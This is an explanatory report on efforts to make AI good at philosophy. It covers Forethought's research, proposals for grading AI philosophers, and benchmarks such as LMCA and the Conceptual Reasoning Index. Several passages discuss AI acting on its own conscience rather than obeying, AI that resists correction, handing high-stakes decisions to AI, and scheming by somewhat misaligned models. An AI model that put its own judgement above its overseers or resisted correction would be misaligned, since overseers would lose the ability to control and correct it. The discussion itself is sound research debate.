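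Forethought's money comes from private individuals. The foundation Good Ventures, which paid for the CAIS fellowship, decided that Forethought didn't fit its preferences, although its adviser Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) recommends the group to other donors. Forethought's director, Dalton, reported this in *Forethought has room for more funding*, where he called the group "a high variance bet" and said it was unclear how anyone would estimate its value with a quick calculation. A funder therefore learns even less about tractability from a standing group than from a prize.

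Forethought last advertised widely for researchers in autumn 2025. Its *(Senior) Research Fellow* advertisement offered senior fellows £130,000 to £150,000 to lead their own research. Junior fellows would earn £80,000 to £105,000 and spend 20% to 50% of their time on their own research directions. Visitors, including academics on sabbatical, could stay for three to twelve months. Staff hold weekly seminars and have no house views, according to the group's *Careers* page, so a publication doesn't commit the rest of the group to its conclusions.

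The founders modelled Forethought partly on the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University centre that closed in 2024. Forethought is also in Oxford, but it is an independent nonprofit company that depends on donors rather than a university. MacAskill also cofounded the Global Priorities Institute, which took a more academic approach within the university. AI Impacts specialises in philosophy less than these other groups do, and its main contribution to the subject was hosting the 2024 essay competition.

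### The organiser's next project

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran that competition, published *AI Tools for Existential Security* with Lizka Vaintrob through Forethought in March 2025. They wanted people to speed up the development of AI tools that improve human judgement, help groups work towards shared goals, or deal with a particular danger. Funders could do this by paying for data suited to the task, making the tools easier to adopt, and securing computing power. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob conceded that general progress in AI limits how much anyone can speed up this work, but thought even a small speedup could be decisive.

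The emphasis had moved from automating wisdom and philosophy to helping people reason. David Manley and some of the other judges had also come to favor this emphasis after reading the essays. It is unclear whether they persuaded Cotton-Barratt, who may have held this view all along, since the competition had also invited essays on tools.

In November 2026 he returned to a topic closer to philosophy. *Three types of automated alignment work* distinguishes running experiments on AI systems, making particular systems safer, and "conceptual alignment research". The third type, which is largely philosophy, covers theory and judgement about what people are aiming for and how to get there.

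Other people from the earlier programs have also published through Forethought. Thornley and MacAskill proposed training AIs to be averse to risk, so that a badly motivated system would prefer a likely, modest payment to a rebellion that would probably fail. Oscar Delaney, who won $500 in 2024 for arguing against wise AI, has cowritten a paper on how to police distant space settlements. Neither paper is about automating philosophy, but they show that Forethought gives people from short programs somewhere to continue, which CAIS and AI Impacts didn't.

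### Nineteen tools for other people to build

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Forethought published a series of design sketches. Each describes a tool that somebody could make with AI much like today's, estimates its cost and suggests where to start. *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) lists nineteen, including software that negotiates for each party and a search box that returns forecasts.

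The first batch, in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), covers collective epistemics, or how a whole society works out what to trust.

| Tool | What builders would make | How far anyone has got |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Short corrections on any web page, shown only if readers of all kinds would find them helpful | AI writers produce such notes on X |
| Rhetoric highlighting | Marks on sentences that persuade but mislead, or that misreport a source | Early versions of the checking, not yet part of a smooth reading tool |
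| Reliability tracking | Scores for public figures, based on their past claims, forecasts and promises | Early prototypes |
| Epistemic virtue tests | Public rankings of AI systems for bias, flattery and manipulation | Forethought suggests starting with one test |
| Provenance tracing | A trail from any claim back to its original evidence | Entries in FLF's 2026 contest do parts of this |

Forethought estimates that a note on one tweet costs $0.01 to $0.10, which is trivial if thousands of people read it. Rhetoric highlighting is more expensive because the software has to check every sentence. An hour's reading is about 30 pages of 20 sentences each, and five model calls per sentence at 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) make 3 million tokens. That costs from $1 to hundreds of dollars, so at first highlighting would make sense only for texts that are very important or will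 be widely read.

Forethought expects the social problems to be worse than the technical ones. People have to want the tool and trust it, and public figures with bad scores have good reason to attack it. One reader of Forethought's newsletter feared that both left and right would see bias, and proposed a separate language model with completely public training data. Goldhaber says in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* that many such projects have been overambitious and achieved very little, and that getting people to use them is probably the hardest part.

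Reliability trackers are also limited in philosophy, because they score a claim by checking it against primary sources or later events. Where the truth is controversial, Forethought's best guess is to let users choose the sources they trust, or to label the claim as controversial. Neither option would help users judge the reliability of a philosopher who says that AI systems are conscious.

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describe decision aids, which the group calls "angels-on-the-shoulder". One would prepare a briefing before a difficult choice, as a chief of staff does. Another would act as a patient coach, asking questions and pushing back. A third would run in the background and warn people who are about to do something they might regret. The others would recommend reading and plan lessons.

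These come closest to wisdom in Cotton-Barratt's sense, because they are meant to prevent avoidable mistakes. They also offer something to measure. For example, a feed that recommends articles could ask readers a few days later which ones were worth their time, and be trained on the answers. But people can be content with a bad decision years later, and Forethought accepts that decisions people endorse may still be bad for the world.

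Ordinary chatbots already do some of this work. Forethought thinks a basic version of the recommender is possible now, though social media companies that depend on advertising may resist it. For briefings, it suggests starting with choices that many people face in similar form, such as buying a second-hand car, because language models do worse in more unusual situations. This is sensible advice for builders, but it means the tools will arrive last where wisdom matters most, since the decisions that worry Forethought have few precedents.

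### Automating the group's own job

In March 2026, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse published a list of eight projects, which appeared in Forethought's newsletter as *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*. The second project is to automate macrostrategy, including the philosophical reasoning it requires. They think that having AI that is good at this even three to six months earlier could matter a great deal, because people would have its help when deciding, for example, what rights to give digital beings.

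Forethought's explanation of why AI's skill at philosophy lags behind its other skills is more specific than most in this field. Developers improve a model by rewarding good answers, but in philosophy they can't easily generate answers they know to be right. They could pay people to rate the model's arguments instead, but few people are good judges of them. The model also can't learn much by imitation, because great strategic thinking is rare in its training text.

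MacAskill and Moorhouse want someone to collect ratings and examples by hand, perhaps from graduate students in philosophy, and build tests that separate good reasoning from flattery, agreeableness and the avoidance of taboo conclusions. Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have already put together a dataset of conceptual arguments rated by thoughtful people, but MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that training would need dozens of times as many ratings. They also want software around the models that makes them better at strategy, a replacement for journals and peer review that AI researchers can use, and a willingness to spend far more than $100 million on running the models when the time comes.

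This is Forethought's most direct proposal for automating philosophy, and much of it would suit a small funder. A dataset has a known cost, somebody can check whether training on it helps, and it remains useful after the grant ends. They name the difficulty themselves. If good judges are rare, hiring dozens of times more judges will probably lower their average quality, and a model trained on the ratings will learn what the average rater likes.

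The introduction to Forethought's design sketches mentions that the writers experimented with AI assistance "at various points", but not what it contributed. Forethought's *Operations Associate / Manager* advertisement, from summer 2026, refers to staff using more and more custom AI tools, and to the possibility of a "radically greater" computing budget if research is automated. Neither gives the details other researchers could use. Entrants to the contest that Forethought funded had to report how they produced their essays. If each Forethought paper ended with a similar paragraph, dozens of papers would provide a record of what AI can and can't do for people who do this work every day.

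The same advertisement describes a plan to pilot an incubation program later in 2026, in which Forethought would recruit people to found projects based on its research. This would address the risk that others may not act on the lists it publishes.

### How far should an AI follow its own conscience?

In a 2024 essay, Thane Ruthenis raised the problem of when an AI should question its orders. Forethought has taken up this problem in its work on AI character, which covers when and to what degree AI systems are obedient, honest, cooperative or altruistic.

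In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson say AI character has started to get attention because of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's model spec, which set out how each company wants its AI to behave. They think character will have a large effect on how well the future goes, and that it still gets far too little attention. In an interview with Rob Wiblin, MacAskill placed the interesting debate between the extremes of an AI that simply does as users ask and one with goals entirely its own, which helps only if somebody pays it or it feels like it.

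Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI should be somewhat less than fully obedient. We admire a lorry driver who stops to help at a crash even though it will delay the delivery, or a delivery driver who knocks on the door of an elderly resident whose post has piled up. The paper argues that AI should sometimes do the same.

The main argument against it is safety. Many researchers want AI to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, and an AI that acts on its own view of the good may resist correction when it disagrees. *AI character is a big deal*, a reply to critics of this kind on LessWrong, accepts that an AI built purely for corrigibility may be less likely to try to seize power. It treats this as one important consideration in choosing an AI's character, not as a reason to stop choosing.

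The choice determines what an AI does with a good philosophical argument it has found. A purely obedient system would report the argument if someone asked, while an AI with moral drives might raise it unprompted or act on it. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) covers AI advisers, but its writer had spent only a couple of days on the problem and called the conclusions very tentative.

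Forethought wants somebody to build an independent organisation that tests AI character. It would test models in long conversations, or in situations with many AI agents, and compare their behaviour with the developer's published spec. It would also try to settle questions that the specs leave open, such as whether an AI should obey a law that nobody enforces any more. Forethought says it is working on this itself, and it has advised companies on their specs. Of all its projects, this one is the closest to practical use, because companies already write and revise specs.

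### "Can AI do philosophy?"

Forethought's most direct treatment of the subject is *Can AI do philosophy?*, a July 2026 guest post by a former visiting scholar who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds at about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. The figure doesn't come from a calculation, and it isn't a forecast of whether or when anyone will build such AI. Bentham's Bulldog also claims that AI will probably get closer to the right answers than humans, even if it doesn't reach them.

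A month earlier, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argued in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AI make most high-stakes decisions. The AI would first have to prove trustworthy, hold stable preferences, change its moral views for good reasons, run something like a company well, and impress professional philosophers. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future run on a compromise between moral theories would have less than a tenth of the value of one run on the correct theory, and that a future nobody guides would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. If so, a future guided by an AI that gets philosophy right would be worth more than a hundred times as much as an unguided one.

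Bentham's Bulldog gives three general reasons for hope. First, philosophers mostly work without experiments, so AI could progress quickly in philosophy once there is enough of it. Second, a world with superintelligent AI will have plenty of thinking available to invent better methods. Third, humans know many things that nobody can verify, such as that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago with false traces of a past, even though evolution selected our ancestors for having children and not for being right about such things. Developers will aim much more directly at clear thinking, so their systems should do better.

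The post by Bentham's Bulldog says people know without verification that stars go on existing after they pass beyond the part of the universe we can see. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that people know this from physics, which rests on many observations, and concluded that philosophy advances through evidence, not reflection. The reader is right about the stars. But no observation counts against a universe that began five minutes ago, since everything would look the same, so part of the analogy still holds.

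The more serious weakness is in the harder examples. Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once. If it lands tails, they wake her twice, wiping her memory of the first waking before the second. The problem is how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. Bentham's Bulldog is sure the answer is a third, and other philosophers are just as sure it is a half. At least one side is wrong to think it knows the answer, and nobody has shown which. Examples that everyone accepts can't show that people, or AI systems modelled on them, can settle a question on which experts disagree.

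AI might lack something that humans have and that philosophy requires. For example, a system that can't feel pain might not understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog answers that models learn human intuitions from human writing, and that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, people should build conscious AI to do the moral thinking. People would then need to determine whether an AI is conscious before trusting its philosophy, but that is one of the questions they wanted AI to help answer.

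### If nobody does anything special

The least ambitious scenario in the post is that AI models just keep improving. They would become like very sharp philosophers, quicker than the best humans at finding objections and stating claims precisely, but would have no new ability to settle old disputes. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most of the possible value would still be lost in this scenario, because philosophers are far from agreeing on the answers and AIs probably would be too. But he thinks sensible and morally motivated AI would make better decisions than people do now.

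A more hopeful possibility is that AI systems become competent at philosophy by default. General intelligence may be one faculty, so that whatever makes a system superb at science also makes it superb at philosophy. The post leaves this open, because reasoning might only make a person's beliefs consistent with one another, which doesn't correct them if the person starts from wrong intuitions.

By contrast, *Can AI make advancements in moral philosophy by writing*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that superintelligent AI will be comparatively weak at philosophy. It defines philosophy roughly as the problems people don't yet know how to study, since the others have split off into their own fields. It argues that people can't train an AI for a skill they don't understand, so philosophy would be the last thing it learned. A commenter on Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do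 human-like philosophy* warned that AI systems might outdo humans in most areas while lagging in philosophy, and that by the time anybody noticed, it could be too late to pause.

The two forecasts are partly compatible, since an AI could be worse at philosophy than at chemistry and still be far better at philosophy than any person. The commenter's worry depends on how far AI's ability in philosophy lags its ability in other fields while people are deciding how much to hand over to it.

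### The ladder

Bentham's Bulldog then sets out two plans for people who don't want to leave it to chance. One relies on good philosophy being easier to recognise than to produce. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit, a leading moral philosopher of the last century, did it very well, but few could write as well themselves. So human philosophers could grade AI systems, and developers could train the systems on the grades until they were somewhat better than the graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on.

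Graders would mark essays on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. The exception would be a conclusion such as that the Earth is flat, which presumably means the reasoning went wrong somewhere. Developers would also train several separate lines of AI philosophers this way. People could then trust the conclusions the lines agreed on and treat the other questions as still open.

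A newsletter reader asked why anyone thinks recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. The doubt has some merit, because a grader looking at a brand-new argument lacks the decades of other people's objections that helped Parfit's readers judge his work. Bentham's Bulldog grants that recognition might stop being easier at some level, but would be surprised if a pattern that holds in other fields stopped abruptly.

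Small errors would also build up. If each generation has a 95% chance of passing sound standards to the next, the chance that the standards survive twenty generations is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Nobody at the start could tell whether they had survived by reading the last generation's work. Agreement between different lines of generations would help only if the lines were independent. Lines that began with the same graders, or learned from the same internet, could agree because they shared a mistake.

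The post itself raises another way the ladder could fail. The ideal Kantian may be neither better nor worse at philosophy than the ideal utilitarian. Grading for skill would then produce more and more skilled Kantians and utilitarians without showing which view is right.

### Choosing a way of thinking by its record

Bentham's Bulldog calls the other plan arguably the most promising and credits it to the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for forming beliefs. One might rely heavily on intuitions about particular cases, and another on simple general theories. Developers would then test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science and forecasting, put the unverifiable questions to the best performers, and trust their answers.

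This could go wrong with, for example, two systems that each get 900 out of 1,000 checkable questions right. System A prefers simple theories, while System B prefers theories that fit its intuitions about cases. Someone then asks them a question in population ethics, such as which of several possible futures would be best.

A favours totalism, the view that a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. B thinks this is absurd, because a huge number of people with lives barely worth living could then outrank a smaller number of very happy people. B prefers a critical-level view, on which an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above some threshold, say 5, so B subtracts 5 from each person's welfare before adding up.

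| Future | People | Welfare of each | Value according to A | Value according to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded | 100 billion | 1 | 100 billion | −400 billion |
| Prosperous | 1 billion | 80 | 80 billion | 75 billion |
| Middling | 10 billion | 9 | 90 billion | 40 billion |

A picks the crowded future, while B thinks that future would be worse than having no people at all. Their records are identical, so the plan gives no reason to believe one over the other.

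The plan makes ties likely, because when there is plenty of evidence, it outweighs the differences between constitutions. Say A starts out thinking a simple physical theory ten times as likely as a complicated one, and B thinks the reverse. They see twenty experimental results, each twice as probable if the complicated theory is true. Together these shift the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million. A now favours the complicated theory by about 100,000 to one and B by about 10 million to one, so both give the same answer. Population ethics has no experiments, so A and B would keep their original views. Testing the systems on checkable questions therefore reveals little about their starting points, which people would be relying on most in areas like population ethics.

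Developers could improve the tests by showing the systems only the first two experiments, or by training them only on text written up to 1900, and then checking which systems' early guesses turned out best. This would measure hunches rather than the ability to follow evidence. The post acknowledges that a preference for simplicity might still be a good guide to physics but a bad one to ethics, and that in ethics everything may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

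Bentham's Bulldog replies that the plan gets about as close as people can get, and that if it fails, it is hard to see what could assure anyone that AI had the right answers. Bentham's Bulldog also argues that superintelligent systems should be free of many ordinary human biases, such as caring little about large numbers because nobody can picture them. But this doesn't help to choose between A and B. A could say that B's horror at the crowded future comes from this bias, a failure to imagine 100 billion lives, and B could say that A has mistaken a sound moral judgement for a failure of imagination.

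A reader argued in the comments that if checkable and uncheckable subjects differ in relevant ways, people should reason about those differences and adjust for them, since they don't have to rely on a track record alone. Someone who appears to be the post's author replied that the plan did need something more, and that developers should also test the systems on unverifiable questions where people are confident of the answer. The reader thought that was better but still not enough, because people can also ask whether the rules a system follows are plausible in themselves, and somebody has to decide how to label an answer "right" in the first place.

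The extra test would catch a system that saw nothing wrong with pointless agony, but A and B would both pass it. Separating them would require a confident human verdict on the crowded future, and people wouldn't need to ask if they already had one.

The post's last safeguard is to mix the views of the best systems rather than choose one. In the table, an equal mix might select the middling future, which achieves 90% of the maximum value by A's view and a little over half by B's. That is better than letting either system choose alone. But the weights depend on how many systems of each type the developers happened to train, and three like A and one like B would give a different future. In the earlier essay, Bentham's Bulldog would weight each view in a compromise by the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection, such as 50% for totalists, but no one can observe that share.

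## How good AI systems have become at philosophy without dedicated programs

The benefit of a program to automate philosophy is the progress that wouldn't have happened without it. Suppose ordinary work at AI companies will produce systems as good as professional philosophers by 2029. A $1 million grant that brings this forward by three months has gained only those three months. If ordinary work will never get there, the same grant might achieve far more, or nothing, because whatever stopped the companies could also stop the grantee. Evidence that AI lags in philosophy therefore doesn't show much about whether a grant would help until somebody knows the cause. A funder can pay for missing training data, but can't easily pay for a way to tell right answers from wrong ones.

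### Philosophers mark the answers blind

*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a yearly comparison, from 2023 to 2025, of answers by Chinese-speaking philosophy professors and an AI. Sixteen students and scholars wrote questions meant to expose a machine and agreed on a six-part marking scheme. Eleven professors each answered one question a year, and an OpenAI model answered all of them. The sixteen, a few of whom later dropped out, then marked the answers out of five without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them.

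| Year | Model | AI average | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI led on every part of the marking scheme. Its lead was widest on coherence, 4.7 to 4.0, and narrowest on originality, 3.8 to 3.6. Yet in interviews the same markers said that AI couldn't think originally, and one complained that it never questions the framework it is given. The markers may have been prejudiced against AI, or smooth writing may have raised its marks, even for originality, by making thin arguments look complete.

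The human side of the comparison was also weak. Participants received 40 yuan a year, less than $6, which gave the professors little reason to produce their best work. If two of the eleven professors had written hurried answers that scored two points below their usual standard, the human average would have dropped by 0.36, most of the AI's lead of 0.44.

Nine of the sixteen markers were students when the study began, which may also matter. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of research with language models, reports that AI philosophy convinces non-specialists, but professionals notice differences. In July 2026 Bentham's Bulldog judged current models worse than PhD students but better than most undergraduates at answering philosophical questions. That is a lower grade than Meng's markers gave the much older GPT-4.5, but it comes from one person who knew that AI had written the answers.

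### Questions with a right answer

Some questions in philosophy have parts that anyone competent can check. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor offers you an open box containing $1,000 and a closed one. It has put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal decision theory counts only what your choice brings about. It recommends taking both boxes, because the money is already there or it isn't. Evidential decision theory also counts what your choice reveals about the prediction. If the predictor is right with probability p, the two options are equally good on this theory when

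p × $1,000,000 = (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000

which gives p = 0.5005. With any predictor more accurate than that, evidential decision theory recommends taking only the closed box.

Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about which decision theory is right, but what each theory recommends can be calculated. In 2024 the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues, including the essay judge Linh Chi Nguyen, published a dataset of questions on decision theory. They found that models with more general ability reasoned better about these questions.

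DTBench, a benchmark that Oesterheld mostly wrote, covers the same kind of problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, says the benchmark has 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on which random guessing would score 40%. Another 130 questions ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and don't count towards the score. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the 407 correctly.

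Companies have little commercial reason to teach models about Newcomb's problem, so this skill looks like a by-product of general progress. A funder who paid to train it now would be wasting money. But the 407 questions resemble an exam on what the theories say, while the 130 questions that nobody can score cover the dispute between the theories.

### Marking objections instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models judge arguments about questions whose answers aren't known. For example, nobody knows whether utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total welfare, is true, but people can often agree that one objection to it is good and another misses the point. The dataset pairs short position texts with critiques of them. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities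 such as how central its target is, how damaging it is and whether its claims are correct, and then give it an overall rating. A model rates the same critiques, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

One of the texts argues that facts alone can show what somebody ought to do. In its example, Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports a belief, and people can believe false things. The moral claim is hidden in the second premise, and a critique making that point scored between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a leading model of 2025, gave the bad critique 0.9 and praised its precision. The critique's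 short, clear and confident writing is probably part of why the model overrated it.

Emery Cooper rated nearly everything in the dataset. Other experts' ratings of the same critiques were closer to Cooper's than those of GPT-5, the best model tested at the time. The table gives the average difference from Cooper's ratings, so lower numbers mean closer agreement.

| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's difference from Cooper | GPT-5's difference from Cooper |
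|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The experts still disagreed with one another, usually because they had read a text differently. In a trial with 52 critiques, four to six people rated separately and then discussed the results for seven or eight hours. Three large disagreements remained, including one over how compelling an invented example felt. On another critique, raters who disagreed about whether its conclusion was true ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was. That is encouraging for grading AI philosophers on skill instead of on whether the grader agrees with them, as the ladder plan of Bentham's Bulldog requires.

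However, the raters came from one small research circle and share a style of philosophy that emphasizes explicit, almost mathematical argument. A scholar of Hegel or of Buddhist thought might rate the same critiques differently, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters could have produced different results. A model that matched these raters perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes they share.

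A model could also score fairly well just by recognising the team's writing style, because AI-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak and long ones written by the team are almost always strong. Someone could test for this by rewriting every critique in the same plain style and checking whether the model's scores fall.

By August 2026 the team had enlarged the dataset to 1,461 arguments against 560 texts and named it LMCA. According to Epoch AI, the main score is now the correlation between the model's overall marks and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The score doesn't penalize leniency. If the experts mark three critiques 0, 0.4 and 1, a model that marks them 0.5, 0.7 and 1 still scores 100, even though it gave half marks to a worthless critique. Because the experts themselves disagree, the team estimates that the best possible judge would score about 85.

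### Consistency and borrowed opinions

Philosophers often test a set of beliefs by looking for contradictions, which they can do without knowing which beliefs are true. ACCoRD, another of the Redwood team's benchmarks, tests models this way. It might ask one copy of a model how likely it is that some AI system is conscious, and another copy how likely it is that the system is conscious and has rights. If the answers are 30% and 40%, the model has contradicted itself, because two things can't be more likely together than either one is alone. The benchmark's score is based on 567 such constraints that the team checked by hand.

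*Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) also distinguishes changing a belief when only the stakes have changed from choosing an action that doesn't fit the belief. A model makes the first mistake if it gives a higher chance of rain because you are wearing an expensive coat, and the second if it puts the chance of rain at 90% but tells you to leave your umbrella at home. Earlier evaluations summarised in the paper found that the leading models were fairly coherent, but that their behaviour sometimes didn't match their stated beliefs.

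Failing a consistency test is more informative than passing one. A model that contradicts itself about consciousness isn't a reliable guide to it, but a consistent model can still be wrong, just as someone who thinks the Earth is 6,000 years old can have consistent beliefs.

Cooper and colleagues combine the three benchmarks into the Conceptual Reasoning Index, giving LMCA 60% of the weight and the other two 20% each. The highest realistic score is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). In August 2026 the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since.

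Agreement with experts is weaker evidence of philosophical ability when a model may be repeating them. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared the views of a simulated population of experts with those of real physicists and philosophers of science on 30 statements. The average views differed by 8.4% for physicists and 8.9% for philosophers, but the real experts disagreed among themselves more than the simulated ones did. A close match on averages can also be misleading. If half of all philosophers fully accept a statement and half fully reject it, their average is neutral, and a model that always gives a neutral answer matches it exactly even though no philosopher is neutral.

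Most tests of moral reasoning score a model's verdict, which depends on both its values and its reasoning. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure the reasoning separately. It scores how well models reconstruct standard arguments for and against the main moral theories, whatever conclusion the models favour. The arguments come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is free online, so they may have been in the models' training data. The paper also varies the output format, the wording of the question and the use of the source text to check whether the test measures reasoning or format. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to law, with a benchmark that has one task for understanding theories of what law is and another for using them in legal reasoning.

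Conceptual analysis, in which philosophers propose a definition, look for a case it gets wrong, and repair it, is harder for a model to do from memory. Someone who defines a bachelor as an unmarried man, for example, has to decide whether the Pope is one. Drucker and Mahowald had one copy of a model attack definitions and another repair them, through thousands of rounds on 20 concepts. Human experts judged many of the counterexamples invalid. This fits the Aunt Dahlia mistake and suggests that models are weakest at finding new objections that work, the step that moves a philosophical debate forward.

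### The distance from proofs

AI helped to settle the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but whether utilitarianism is true remains as open as it was. When Cooper and colleagues drafted their account of conceptual questions in September 2025, they gave the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a question that isn't conceptual, because mathematicians have an accepted way to settle it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude, on 20 November 2026. The next day the communities around Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. In October OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

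Computers can check proofs, so developers can reward good attempts millions of times without paying anyone to read them. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

Much of their evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which Narayanan also worked on. The researchers gave the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejecting both. The agents had done all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on tiny datasets, presented weak negative results as findings and left more than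 half the money unspent.

The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, so recognising bad work was easier than fixing it. This gives the ladder plan some support, but it also shows that recognition achieves little alone. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in nearly all the same ways, but newer models may do better.

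Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and so has Epoch AI's index of general ability. The two indexes use different units, so comparing their slopes can't show whether philosophy is falling further behind, but philosophical judgement does seem to improve as models improve generally. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the limit of LMCA around August 2027. Models would then judge short critiques about as well as the experts do, but would still be a long way from solving a major open problem in philosophy.

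In 2025, letting models reason at length before answering hardly improved their judgement of arguments, which may help explain why philosophy lags. Claude Opus 4.1's error fell from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that developers train this kind of reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, and that it doesn't carry over to subjects without checkable answers.

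If they are right, expert ratings could supply part of what is missing, and they take fairly little time. Rating a short critique takes an expert 5 to 15 minutes, so all 2,140 ratings in the enlarged dataset represent perhaps 360 hours. MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed that training would need dozens of times as many ratings. Thirty times as many would take about six person-years, slightly less than the CAIS fellows' combined work in 2023. This estimate excludes the time needed to collect the texts, settle disagreements and find enough good raters, and the benchmarks don't show whether such training would work.

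### Who measures, and whom the companies hire

The funded programs produced very little of this measurement. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, built the index with Anthropic. The index's main link to the programs is Nguyen, the essay judge. Gabriel Recchia's datasets of flawed answers are related, but they cover subjects where the right answer isn't in dispute. Bradford Saad had asked for tests of philosophical reasoning after reading the essays, and a standing team took nearly two years to produce a good set.

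*A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026, on LessWrong) argues against speeding up AI's conceptual reasoning on the grounds that today's models are already somewhat misaligned, and that weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming against the people who run them. Those who favour speeding it up see this as a serious drawback but expect the gain to AI safety to be larger. The steady rise in scores weakens both positions a little. If AI will become good at philosophy anyway, the protection williawa describes is temporary, and a dedicated program mainly changes how soon it ends and how much safety research people can do with AI's help before then.

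A growing number of AI labs are employing philosophers, according to a July report by the American broadcaster NPR, *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers to help develop their models* (Mohammad, Detrow and Yu, 2026). MSN's *Why big AI labs are hiring more philosophers* (2026), which summarises an article in The Economist, says that some labs recruit them before they graduate. MacAskill told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in an interview that Anthropic and OpenAI had teams working on their models' character and that Google DeepMind, when he last heard, did not. DeepMind does employ philosophers, including Iason Gabriel.

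Their published work mostly concerns how models should behave. Gabriel says that efforts to make AI systems humbler about what they know have reduced invented facts across the industry, though MSN's summary gives no figures to support this. Such work makes a model a more honest adviser, and companies have good commercial reasons to pay for it because customers notice flattery and false claims. They are much less likely to notice whether a model has the right view of population ethics. If general progress doesn't produce that kind of ability, company hiring probably won't either, unless companies decide they need it for their own safety work. Anthropic's part in the index suggests that Anthropic might.
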